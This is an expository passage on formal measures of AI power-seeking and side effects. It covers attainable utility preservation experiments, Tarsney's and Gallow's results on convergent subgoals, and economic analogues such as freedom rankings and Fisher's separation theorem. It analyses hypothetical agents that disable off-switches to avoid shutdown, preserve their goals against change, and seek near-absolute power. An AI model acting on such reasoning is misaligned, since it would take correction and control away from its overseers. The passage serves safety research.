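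The designer supplies the robot's main reward function $R$ and a set of auxiliary ones $R_1,\ldots,R_N$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the value the robot could obtain for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then acted as well as possible for that goal. Let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

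The robot is then trained on its main reward minus a multiple of this penalty:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the robot could obtain a value of 10 for each if it did nothing. Action $a$ leaves the obtainable values at 10 and 4, while action $b$ leaves them at 5 and 10.

| Goals counted | Penalty for $a$ | Penalty for $b$ | Larger effect |
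|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0 | 5 | $b$ |
| Second only | 6 | 0 | $a$ |
| Both | 6 | 5 | $a$ |
| Both, with the first goal's rewards doubled | 6 | 10 | $b$ |

The two actions are the same in every row, so whoever writes the list of goals decides which one counts as more drastic. The units of reward matter too, as they did for POWER, because doubling the first goal's rewards reverses the order. The two actions tie when the first goal has 1.2 times the weight of the second.

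### Scale, baseline and discount

Dividing the penalties by a scale is meant to remove arbitrary units. Turner and colleagues suggest using the total value the robot could obtain for the auxiliary goals if it did nothing. In the example this is 20, which gives scaled penalties of 0.30 for $a$ and 0.25 for $b$. If all the auxiliary rewards double, the scale doubles too, and the scaled penalties stay the same. If only the first goal's rewards double, they become 0.20 and 0.33, so dividing by the scale doesn't prevent the reversal.

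The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much main reward the robot should give up to avoid a given change. Suppose $a$ earns a main reward of 1 and $b$ earns 0.98. With the original scaled penalties, $a$ scores higher if $\lambda$ is below 0.4, and $b$ scores higher if it is above. So $\lambda$ is an exchange rate, but the designer chooses it, and it needn't have anything to do with what serves the main goal.

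The penalty also needs a *baseline*. If the robot compares the present with the starting state, it will be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. It could instead compare the present with what would have happened if it had never acted. But suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact. This gives the robot a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing *at that step*.

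Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve goals, because a robot that is about to be shut down can do better at almost any goal by disabling its off-switch. If only losses counted, it could do so without a penalty.

However, comparing a single step can miss a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step that the robot stays on, and the robot has two steps in which to disable the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling it now gives a value of 250. Doing nothing now gives 249, because the robot could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is only 1, even though the values of staying on and shutting down differ by about 250. One remedy is to predict what would happen if the robot did nothing for several steps, and compare the results at the end.

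The discount factor also affects what counts as a large change. When it is low, the auxiliary values depend mostly on the robot's immediate surroundings, so even taking a step incurs a large penalty.

### Five small worlds and random goals

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five *gridworlds*, simple simulated worlds made of square cells. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without, respectively, pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task. The researchers subtracted 2 points if it caused the side effect, but the agent did not observe this penalty.

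The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions that gave each state a random number between 0 and 1, so they contained no information about crates, people or vases. The experiments compared the full method with versions that each changed one design choice, an agent with no penalty, and *relative reachability*, an earlier method that penalises making other states harder to reach. A pass in the table means the best available outcome.

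| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Full method, looking several steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Comparing one step only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Baseline: the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
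| Baseline: never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The failures mostly match the reasoning behind the design. The agent that compared the world with how it would have been without any action put the vase back on the belt, and the agent that ignored gains disabled the off-switch. The agent that compared the world with its starting state stopped the pallet, because letting it continue would have changed that state. These are small worlds with one side effect each, and Turner and colleagues invented the off-switch test themselves, so the results are better evidence about individual design choices than about how the method would perform in a real factory.

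The result about the random goals is more surprising. Turner and colleagues reason that if the values of different goals were unrelated, they would have had to generate an enormous number of goals before finding one that discouraged side effects, but five were enough. They conclude that an agent's prospects for different goals tend to rise and fall together. When they do, the choice of goals for the list matters little. But every side effect that the random goals discouraged was a large or lasting change to what the agent could do. The experiment didn't test a choice like the one between $a$ and $b$, where each action helps one goal at the expense of another.

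### One learned goal in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and small disturbances can spread. SafeLife adds an agent that can move and create or destroy cells. It has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds.

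The agent's task was either to build patterns of grey cells or to remove red ones. Its reward ignored green cells, and the researchers scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed them. Random rewards for every state would have taken far too long to learn here, so the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to summarise each view of the game as a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how much of this reward it could earn, and in most of the tasks it then trained for 3.9 million steps with the penalty.

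The researchers compared it with agents trained without a penalty by PPO, a standard algorithm. They used randomly generated sets of eight levels, usually four sets per task, and trained each agent five times on every set.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
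| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The benefit varied considerably between tasks, and so did the effect of changing the auxiliary goal. When the researchers replaced the learned summary with a random one, side effects in the red-cell task were no lower than PPO's. In the task where cells appeared at random, the random summary still cut side effects by 48%. A simpler penalty for any change from the starting position caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks, but those agents earned less reward, and usually none when new cells kept appearing.

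The researchers also tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary goals on the easy building task. In the gridworlds, adding goals had reduced side effects without hurting performance on the main task. The SafeLife results for four and eight goals surprised them, and they said they would need to understand the learned values better to explain those results. Summaries made of more numbers generally led to more side effects, perhaps because the resulting goals were harder to learn. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further eventually made it stop moving.

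Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal is often enough because destroying a pattern makes things worse for a wide range of goals. That would explain the successes, but results differed between tasks and between summaries, so the choice of goal still mattered. The agent also has to learn the value of an auxiliary goal, so a goal that would be informative in principle can work poorly in practice.

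### Later approaches to side effects

*Be Considerate* (2021) describes several approaches. One rewards an agent for its ability to complete tasks it might face in future, and a more complicated version compares that ability with what it would have been under a baseline policy. This approach rewards the agent for being prepared instead of penalizing it for change, but the designer still has to specify the possible tasks. Other approaches protect somebody else's prospects. The agent can give weight to the value that another agent could obtain, or earn an extra reward for a person's estimated empowerment.

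*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original method. The method has to compute the best achievable values for every auxiliary goal, offers no formal guarantee about how often an agent will break a safety limit, and has no principled way of choosing $\lambda$ to meet a safety target. In the example with two goals, the robot should take action $a$ if $\lambda=0.3$ and action $b$ if $\lambda=0.5$, and the designer would have no principled reason to pick one value over the other.

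## Why no measure that ignores ends can rank every choice

POWER requires a goal distribution, empowerment requires a horizon, and attainable utility preservation requires a list of goals. A measure that required none of these couldn't match every agent's choices, because agents with the same abilities but different ends sometimes choose differently. Tarsney shows that some rankings can still predict, for some pairs of options, which one an agent with unknown ends is more likely to take, but proves that no ranking can do this for every pair.

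### Positions as sets of lotteries

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a *decision tree*, a diagram that branches at each choice or chance event and ends in outcomes. A *strategy* specifies what the agent will do at every choice, possibly at random. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and this list of probabilities is a *lottery*. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

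Suppose that an agent will move to one of four towns, and that an official will draw the town from a hat containing one slip for each. An agent with no influence over the draw faces a single lottery, with a 1/4 chance of each town. Two privileges would give it some control:

- a *veto* lets it remove one slip, leaving a 1/3 chance of each remaining town;
- a *boost* lets it add two slips for one town, which raises that town's chance to 1/2 and lowers the chance of each other town to 1/6.

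With either privilege, the agent can still get a 1/4 chance of each town by choosing at random which slip to remove or which town to boost.

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, with utilities between 0 and 1. He represents an observer's ignorance of the agent's ends by drawing its utility function at random from a goal distribution, which must meet three conditions. It must be *symmetric*, so that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. It must be *regular*, so that it rules out no range of utilities, however narrow. And it must give no probability to utility functions that value all outcomes equally, because an agent indifferent between all outcomes would have no ends to pursue.

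He assumes nothing else about the distribution. High utilities may be common or rare, and knowing the utility of one outcome may help predict the utility of another. A ranking counts as a guide to what a "random agent" will do only if it works for *every* distribution that meets the three conditions. The test is this strict because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's ends has no grounds for preferring any one of these distributions.

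### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney defines four relations between positions. In the table, an agent must choose between positions X and Y, and picks at random if they are equally good.

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X allows every lottery that Y allows, and at least one more | More likely to choose X |
| Interiority | X also allows a small change in any direction to every lottery that Y allows | Certain to choose X (probability 1) |
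| Permuted inclusion | X includes all of Y's lotteries after we swap some outcomes, and at least one more | At least as likely to choose X |
| Permuted interiority | X stands in the interiority relation to Y after we swap some outcomes | More likely to choose X |

For example, an agent that can veto only the northern town has more power by inclusion than one with no influence, since it can always choose not to use the veto. It gains from the limited veto only if it likes the northern town less than the average of the other three. Otherwise the two positions are equally good for it, and it picks one at random. If half of all possible agents would gain, 75% will take the limited veto.

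Under interiority, the full veto is better than no influence, because it lets the agent move a little probability from any town to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the towns can use this to get a better lottery. The boost is better than no influence for the same reason.

Tarsney points out that when the interiority relation holds, the agent will also run some risk to reach the more powerful position. How much risk depends on its ends. Suppose an agent would be happy in three of the four towns, with a utility of 1 for each of them and 0 for the fourth. Its expected utility is 3/4 with no influence and 5/6 with the boost, so it should accept up to a 10% risk of going to the town it dislikes to get the boost. An agent that wants only one of the towns has an expected utility of 1/4 with no influence and 1/2 with the boost, so it should accept up to a 50% risk of going to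 a town it doesn't want.

Inclusion can't compare a veto over the northern town with a veto over the southern town, although the two seem to give equal power. We can solve this by swapping the outcomes before comparing the vetoes. A random agent is as likely to dislike one town as the other, so it is equally likely to want either veto.

But extra options don't always make a position more popular. In an example of Tarsney's with three outcomes, going up leads to a 1/2 chance of A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries. The first gives a 1/3 chance of A and a 1/2 chance of B, the second gives a 1/6 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B, and both give a 1/6 chance of C. The first is the lottery from going up with A and B swapped, so going down offers a copy of that lottery and one more. An agent that prefers A to B goes up, and one that prefers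 B to A goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. The extra lottery doesn't change this because it appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

Permuted interiority avoids this problem. Suppose one hat favours the northern town and can't be altered, while another favours the southern town just as strongly but lets the agent change every town's chances slightly. A random agent is more likely to choose the hat it can alter, but an agent that cares a great deal about living in the north will still choose the hat that favours the northern town.

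Several convergent subgoals fit these relations if we idealise a little. A destroyed agent can no longer act, so destruction leaves it with a single lottery. If the agent could get that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival is, by inclusion, at least as good as destruction. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may come close to interiority if they help with every possible end.

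But Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs, which inclusion and interiority can't rank. The theorem-proving system's choice between backup copies and computers is an example.

### The veto against the boost

Suppose the agent can have the veto or the boost, but not both. None of the four relations ranks these two options. Tarsney's proof that no other ranking can do better uses a choice like this and depends on the two sorts of agent already described.

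| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with every town except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy with only one town | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that dislikes one town can remove that town's slip and be sure of a good result, while the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of the bad town. For the agent that likes only one town, removing one of the other slips raises the chance of the good town to 1/3, but the boost raises it to 1/2.

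We can work out what any other agent should do. Let its utilities for the towns be $u_1\leq u_2\leq u_3\leq u_4$. It would veto the worst town or boost the best one, so the veto is worth $(u_2+u_3+u_4)/3$ and the boost is worth $u_4/2+(u_1+u_2+u_3)/6$. The difference is

$$\text{Veto}-\text{Boost}=\frac{u_2+u_3-u_1-u_4}{6}$$

The agent should therefore choose the veto if the average of its two middle towns is closer to its best town than to its worst. We can't determine whether this is so if we know only that the agent has some ends.

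Suppose the four utilities are independent random numbers, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Then exactly half of the agents prefer the veto. If we square each number, low utilities become more common, and about 31% (exactly $1-\ln 2$) prefer the veto. If we subtract each squared number from 1, high utilities become more common, and about 69% prefer the veto. All three distributions meet Tarsney's conditions.

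A ranking that places the veto above the boost is therefore wrong about most agents when low utilities are common. A ranking that places the boost higher is wrong about most agents when high utilities are common, and a tie is wrong in both cases. These are the only possibilities, so no complete ranking passes the test. Tarsney proves the same for any finite set of three or more outcomes, using distributions in which almost every agent is close to one of the two extremes in the table.

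One measure he suggests an observer might try is the highest probability that the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. With four towns, the veto and the boost both score about 0.65, so this measure can't predict that about 69% of agents will prefer one of them. One-step empowerment is 0.42 bits for the veto and 0.21 bits for the boost, if the agent observes which town it ends up in. An observer who relied on empowerment would expect the agent to choose the veto, and would usually be wrong about agents that find most towns disappointing.

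Tarsney attributes the result to the fact that different ends call for different kinds of power. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants protection from a few very bad outcomes, while one that is hard to please mainly wants to make a few very good outcomes more likely. If an agent finds almost all outcomes about equally good, it will want influence over the few exceptions. If it finds half of them good and half bad, it will mainly want to end up in the good half and won't care much about the very best or worst.

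The same difference can appear in a choice between subgoals. Spending on protection often works like the veto, because it removes a bad outcome and leaves the others unchanged. Buying resources for an ambitious project often works like the boost. Predicting whether a system will prefer backups or computers therefore requires knowing something about how its utilities are spread out, even if it doesn't matter which particular outcomes the system likes.

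### What the proof leaves open

An observer can compare every pair of positions after choosing a goal distribution. With equally likely values, the average agent can achieve an expected utility of 0.6 with either the veto or the boost. With squared values, the averages are 0.42 for the veto and 0.44 for the boost. These averages are a version of POWER and, like it, change with the distribution.

Treating the values as equally likely makes agents that are easy to please exactly as common as agents that are hard to please. This is a substantial claim about what agents want, even if an observer chooses it for its simplicity. It could be a good guess about a particular group of systems, and evidence about that group could support it, but it doesn't follow from knowing nothing.

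Even with a fixed distribution, predicting each choice separately doesn't always give a single ranking. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have any of three preference orders: ABC, BCA, or CAB. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3, so the predictions form a cycle. Ranking by averages never produces such a cycle, but it can differ from what most agents would choose.

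Tarsney also defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can have whichever outcome it likes best, so no position is worth more to it, whatever its ends. Nobody is likely to have such power, but the value of a position changes smoothly as its lotteries change. Being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is therefore almost as attractive.

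However, agents differ in how much they should risk to get absolute power over the choice of town. Suppose an agent already has the veto, and a failed attempt to gain absolute power would land it in a town with a utility of 0. The agent that wants only one town has an expected utility of 1/3 now and would have 1 after succeeding, so it should accept any risk below 2/3. The agent that dislikes only one town can already avoid it with certainty, so it shouldn't accept any risk. If success gave this agent a 99% chance of the town it chose and a 1% chance of the one it dislikes, it should refuse the attempt even if it were certain to succeed.

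Tarsney similarly expects near-absolute power to tempt most expected-utility maximisers, unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking power are very large. The argument for convergence is therefore more informative about a system with a good chance of overwhelming control than about one in a world like ours. In our world, even the most powerful people can't do whatever they like, and seeking power is risky and rules out some desirable options, such as a quiet private life.

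An agent with absolute power in Tarsney's sense needn't have taken power from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all happen to want the same toppings and are so deferential that any of them could have changed the order by asking. Each friend has absolute power over the order. Power becomes contested when agents want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney's results also assume that the agent cares only about outcomes. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse to seek it even when doing so would lead to a better outcome, and then no ranking could predict its choice with certainty. Tarsney thinks the weaker predictions might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

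### Random desires and three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from similar ignorance but makes more specific assumptions. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns each way the whole world might turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy her desires. The numbers all have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it. Knowing one world's number doesn't help predict another's.

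If Sia cares only about which town she ends up in, these assumptions make her exactly as likely to prefer the veto as the boost. They rule out the lopsided distributions that made most agents favour one or the other. But Gallow usually allows Sia to also care about how an outcome comes about. He argues that real decisions are like this, since an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize more resources.

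He proves that if Sia has just two options in a single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either one. That holds even if one leaves her rich and the other poor, as long as she has no further choices to make. He then finds three biases that appear in larger or longer decisions.

*Sia tends to leave less to chance.* Suppose the numbers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The expected utility of an option with a certain result depends on one number, whereas that of an option with four equally likely results depends on the average of four. Averages vary less, so the second option's expected utility has half the standard deviation. The certain option is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three options, Sia's probabilities of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

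Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep her present desires and then choose between A and B, or change her desires so that she will choose A. Keeping them gives her the better of two results by her present standards, while changing them gives her only one. When the values of all three results come from the same distribution, in two cases out of three the best result is one she can get by keeping her desires.

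Sia tends to choose options that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take only one of five different prizes, offered one per day. On the first day, she compares that day's prize with the best of the other four. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she waits is 4/5. She has this bias whether she makes a complete plan and sticks to it or predicts what she will want to do later, though its size may differ.

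Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He shows that even the bias towards having more choices later can lead an agent to endanger itself. Suppose an agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many more of her possible plans begin with playing than with stopping, so if her desires are random and she commits to a plan, she is much more likely to play.

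The biases can also work against each other. Acquiring technology might give Sia more choices later, but she may not be able to predict what will happen once she has it. In the discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that plans to seek power have an advantage because there are more of them and a disadvantage because they leave more to chance. He doesn't know which effect would be larger in a realistic case.

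A commenter on the draft objects that comparing pairs of complete plans can hide the kind of convergence that matters. Suppose there are ten plans with equally predictable results, and nine begin by improving technology. Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, but there is a 90% chance that the best of the ten begins by improving technology. Gallow's own result about later choices predicts this. The commenter also describes a case in which technology adds no choices but increases the effect of each later action.

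Several commenters doubt that the values of different worlds would be independent, because similar worlds should usually have similar values. If values are independent, a world with one extra grain of sand can be as good or bad as a completely different world, so small changes offer Sia as much as large ones. But if similar worlds have similar values, she needs large changes to get a much better result, and most agents would then have a use for technology that makes their actions more effective. The independence assumption therefore helps explain why Gallow finds so few convergent subgoals.

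Gallow replies that he chose the most natural distribution he could think of, and that anyone who objects to it should propose another. That is a fair response to someone who claims to know what most agents would do. But a different distribution could strengthen or weaken the case for convergence, so his results don't show that survival and resources lack convergent value for agents in general.

### Definitions that make power useful automatically

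Some definitions of power avoid these problems by making power automatically useful. Gallow considers defining power as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up. More power is then always useful, but only in the way that birthday candles are useful if you give up nothing to have them.

If power instead means having more options, it is not automatically useful. Gallow notes that more options take longer to consider and can make other people resentful. Someone might reasonably prefer a shorter list chosen by an expert. Like Carlsmith, he also points out that something can be worth having without being worth the effort of getting it.

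Tarsney agrees that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but denies that they are tautologies. He defines his relations without reference to the agent's ends, so an observer can sometimes apply them without knowing what the agent wants. An observer can also use them to show that an agent will give up something for a more powerful position. But the relations have these uses only because they leave so many pairs of positions unranked.

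### Measuring freedom by counting options

Economists had already met this problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a graduate named Jill whose favourite career is civil engineering. She seems to have more freedom if she can choose it from a wide range of careers than if it is her only option, even though she becomes an engineer in both cases. To measure the difference, an economist has to compare whole menus of careers.

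Inclusion is again the easiest test to defend. A menu gives Jill at least as much freedom as any menu it contains, but this leaves most pairs of menus unranked. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed what happens if we complete the ranking with three plausible axioms:

- all menus with only one option give equal freedom;
- a menu with two options gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them;
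- adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which gives more freedom.

Suppose that one menu contains teaching and law, and another contains nursing and engineering. Teaching alone gives as much freedom as nursing alone. Adding law to both keeps them equal, so teaching and law give as much freedom as nursing and law. Law alone also gives as much freedom as engineering alone, so adding nursing to both makes nursing and law equal to nursing and engineering. The two original menus are therefore equal, and the same reasoning works for any two menus of the same size. Adding an option always increases freedom, so a longer menu always gives more freedom than a shorter one. The three axioms therefore allow only one ranking, which orders menus by their number of options.

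Pattanaik and Xu call this principle "naive". It ranks a menu of three similar teaching jobs in neighbouring schools as offering more freedom than a menu of one teaching job and one engineering job. Most people would disagree, because teaching and engineering differ in ways that matter to someone choosing a career. Foster calls inclusion severely incomplete and counting profoundly arbitrary, and takes both faults as reasons to add information about what people might prefer.

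Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, try counting only *essential* options, those whose removal would reduce the freedom a menu gives. To compare two menus, they combine them and count how many of the combined menu's essential options come from each. This avoids rewarding duplicates, but it can rank menus in a circle.

We can illustrate one of Puppe and Xu's examples with books. Compare three pocket dictionaries for French, German and Spanish, two novels, and one large dictionary that covers all three languages better. The pocket dictionaries beat the novels by three to two, and the novels beat the large dictionary by two to one. But the large dictionary beats the pocket dictionaries by one to zero, because the pocket dictionaries add nothing to a shelf that already holds the large one. Puppe and Xu show that their method avoids such circles only under very restrictive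 conditions, and they suggest that the method needs more information.

Another approach uses the set of preferences a person might have. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, counts one menu as offering more freedom than another if its best option is at least as good under every possible preference and better under some. If Jill might prefer either teaching or engineering, having both gives her more freedom than having only one, but the method can't rank teaching alone against engineering alone. If only one preference is possible, the method ranks menus by their best option, but if every preference is possible, it ranks one menu above another only when the first contains every option in the second and at least one more.

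Kenneth Arrow later extended this method to rank every pair of menus. As Foster explains, Arrow gave each possible preference a probability and a numerical utility function, then averaged the value of each menu's best option across preferences. Kreps's diner uses the same calculation to choose a restaurant, and POWER applies it to states. If every preference is equally likely, Arrow's method can rank menus by their number of options. So a count that seems to ignore preferences can give the same ranking as a very particular assumption about them.

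### Weighing Rawls's primary goods

Political philosophers have argued about a list that closely resembles the list of convergent subgoals. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, social position or plan of life. He argued that, without knowing their particular ends, they could still judge a society by *primary goods*, such as rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, and income and wealth, which a rational person wants whatever else she wants.

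In *The Indexing Problem*, Wolff (2022) explains why Rawls needs an *index*, a single number that combines the primary goods. If one principle provides at least as much of every primary good as another, and more of at least one, everyone should prefer it. But if it provides more opportunity and less wealth, or more income and less power, the list of goods doesn't determine which principle to prefer.

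The student essay *John Rawls' Primary Goods Approach to Justice* compares one person who has 3, 5 and 3 units of three goods with another who has 4, 4 and 4. With equal weights, the totals are 11 and 12, so the second person is better off. If the second good counts three times as much as each of the others, the totals are 21 and 20, and the first person is better off.

Rawls dealt with part of the problem by giving rights and liberties absolute priority over the other goods. This also sets an extreme exchange rate, since no amount of wealth can make up for even a small loss of liberty. Wolff (2013) reports in *The Indexing Problem Part One* that, for the other goods, Rawls admitted we have to rely on "our intuitive capacities". Arrow (1973) objected in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that weighing several primary goods against each other is as difficult as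 comparing different people's utilities, a comparison that primary goods were supposed to make unnecessary.

Rawls wanted his index to be a fair public standard rather than a prediction of people's choices, so it wouldn't fail just because some people would make different trade-offs. A society could agree to count one unit of opportunity as two units of income and defend this as a reasonable compromise. An observer who used the same weights to predict a person's choices would need evidence that that person shared them.

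*Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* argues that Rawls gives no adequate directions for constructing an index, and that *A Theory of Justice* needn't depend on one. The essay replaces the index with a *partial ordering* of people's prospects, which can leave some pairs unranked. For example, an ordering that required at least as much of every good would rank 4, 4 and 4 units of three goods above 3, 3 and 3, but would not rank 4, 4 and 4 against 3, 5 and 3.

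## When agents with different ends agree on the price of means

No ranking of means that ignores ends can fit every agent in every choice, but one might still fit most agents in the choices they actually face. For example, people who want very different things would nearly all rather have $200 than $100, and a firm's shareholders can agree that it should earn more even if they would spend the profit on different things. Economists have worked out fairly precisely what this kind of agreement depends on.

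### Choosing a plan when the results can be exchanged

Suppose an agent must choose between two plans. Plan A yields 100 units of computing, and plan B yields 60 units each of computing and energy. If the agent wants only computing and can't trade, it should choose A, because it has no use for the energy. If it can exchange energy for computing one for one, it should choose B, because it would end up with 120 units of computing.

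The table adds two agents with different ends, and a second price at which a unit of energy buys only half a unit of computing. The numbers in brackets show how much each agent gets of what it wants from the better plan and from the other one.

| What the agent wants | No trade | Energy and computing exchange one for one | Energy at half the price of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only computing | A (100, 60) | B (120, 100) | A (100, 90) |
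| Only energy | B (60, 0) | B (120, 100) | A (200, 180) |
| Equal amounts of both | B (60, 0) | B (60 of each, 50 of each) | A (67 of each, 60 of each) |

Without trade, the agents disagree about which plan is better, but at either price they all prefer the one with the higher market value, because it lets an agent buy anything the other plan would, with something left over. At the lower price, even the agent that wants only energy should choose the plan that produces none.

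Fisher (1930), in *The Theory of Interest*, applied this reasoning to income at different times. A landowner can use his land for mining, farming or forestry. Mining pays $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until the mine is exhausted. Farming pays $450 a year for ever. Forestry pays nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, then $500 a year for ever. The *present value* of an income is the sum of money it is worth today. At an interest rate of 5%, the present value is $9,110 for mining, $9,000 for farming and $8,820 for forestry.

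Fisher shows that even an owner who wants a steady income should open the mine rather than farm. The owner can lend most of the early proceeds and live on $455.50 a year for ever, which is $5.50 more than farming would pay. An owner who prefers to wait, as he would with a forest, should also open the mine. By lending the proceeds, he can reproduce the forest's pattern of payments with each one about 3% larger. Economists call this result Fisher's *separation theorem*, because the choice of project doesn't depend on when the owner wants to spend the income.

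The interest rate is the market's exchange rate between earlier and later income, and the best use of the land depends on it. Farming has the highest present value at 4.5%, and forestry does at 4%. The owners therefore agree on a ranking at any given interest rate, but the ranking changes with the rate.

The same reasoning applies to the three agents that divided a budget between protection and output, with weights of 1/3, 1 and 3 on later work. If they could exchange present work for later work one for one, all three should spend half the budget on protection, because that split yields the largest total, 1.41 units of work. The agent with a weight of 3 would then trade all its present work for later work and reach a utility of 4.24, compared with 3.16 without trade. The agent with a weight of 1/3 would trade all its later work for present work and reach 1.41 instead of 1.05.

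### Where exchange fails

Fisher assumes that everyone can borrow or lend as much as they like at a single rate, and he calls this assumption "a violent one". Someone who owns only a young forest and can't borrow against it might have to sell some of it or starve before the trees are ready. Fisher says that someone cut off from the loan market might choose a project with a lower present value, depending partly on when he wants his income.

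Agents with different ends can agree on a plan even if they lose a fraction of whatever they exchange. The agent that wants only computing should still choose plan B if it loses less than a third of the energy's value by trading. If it loses more than that, it should choose A, while the agent that wants only energy should choose B however much it would lose by trading. The bigger the gap in market value between two plans, the larger the trading losses must be before the agents' ends affect which plan they should choose.

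Fisher also assumes that each person's trades are too small to move the price. A very large agent selling 60 units of energy might push the price down so far that it gets only 30 units of computing for them. Plan B would then give it 90 units of computing, so it should choose A if it wants only computing. An equally large agent that wants energy should still choose B.

Some goods can't be exchanged at all, including two of the convergent subgoals. An agent can buy backup copies and locks, but once someone has destroyed it for good, it can't buy itself back. Whether insurance could make up for that loss depends on the agent's ends. A theorem-proving system that doesn't mind who proves the theorems could arrange for the insurer to pay another theorem prover, but one that wants to prove them itself would gain nothing from the policy.

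Selling one's goals raises a similar problem. The payment goes to an agent whose goals have changed, so it serves the old goals only to the extent that the agent still has them. If a system gives up half its interest in theorems for a million dollars, it will probably not spend the whole million on theorems.

Fisher's result also concerns how to earn money, not what to buy with it. The market prices of backup copies and computers don't determine how the theorem prover should divide its budget between them.

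### Growing first and specialising later

Even without a market, agents with opposite aims may follow the same plan for a long time if they can reinvest what they produce. Suppose two agents each start with one computer and one power plant. Each computer needs a power plant to run, and each working pair can build two new items per step, of either kind. One agent wants as many computers as possible after ten steps, and the other wants as many power plants as possible.

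Both agents should build equal numbers of computers and power plants for nine steps. Their stocks double at every step, so by then each agent has 512 of each. They should build different things only at the last step, when the first agent builds 1,024 more computers and ends with 1,536, and the second does the same with power plants. If the first agent had built only computers from the start, its single power plant could have powered only one of them, and it would have ended with 21 computers.

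The agents also value their means the same way for most of that time. With two or more steps left and equal stocks, an extra computer is worth as much as an extra power plant to either agent, so the ratio of their shadow prices is one to one. With one step left, an extra power plant is worth nothing to the agent that wants computers. An agent that wants only computers but starts with three computers and one power plant should even begin by building two more power plants.

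Results of this kind are called turnpike theorems, after the American word for a toll road. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) traces the name to Paul Samuelson and his co-authors, who were studying how an economy should accumulate capital. A driver on a long journey should take the fast road even if getting on and off it adds some distance, but the best route for a short journey may not use it at all. In the example, the fast road is balanced growth, and an agent with only one step left should never join it.

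Radner (1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, proves a theorem for planners who care only about the final state of an economy. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to balanced growth in all but a limited number of periods, and this number doesn't increase with the length of the path. If there are ten exceptional periods, they make up half of a twenty-period plan but 1% of a thousand-period one.

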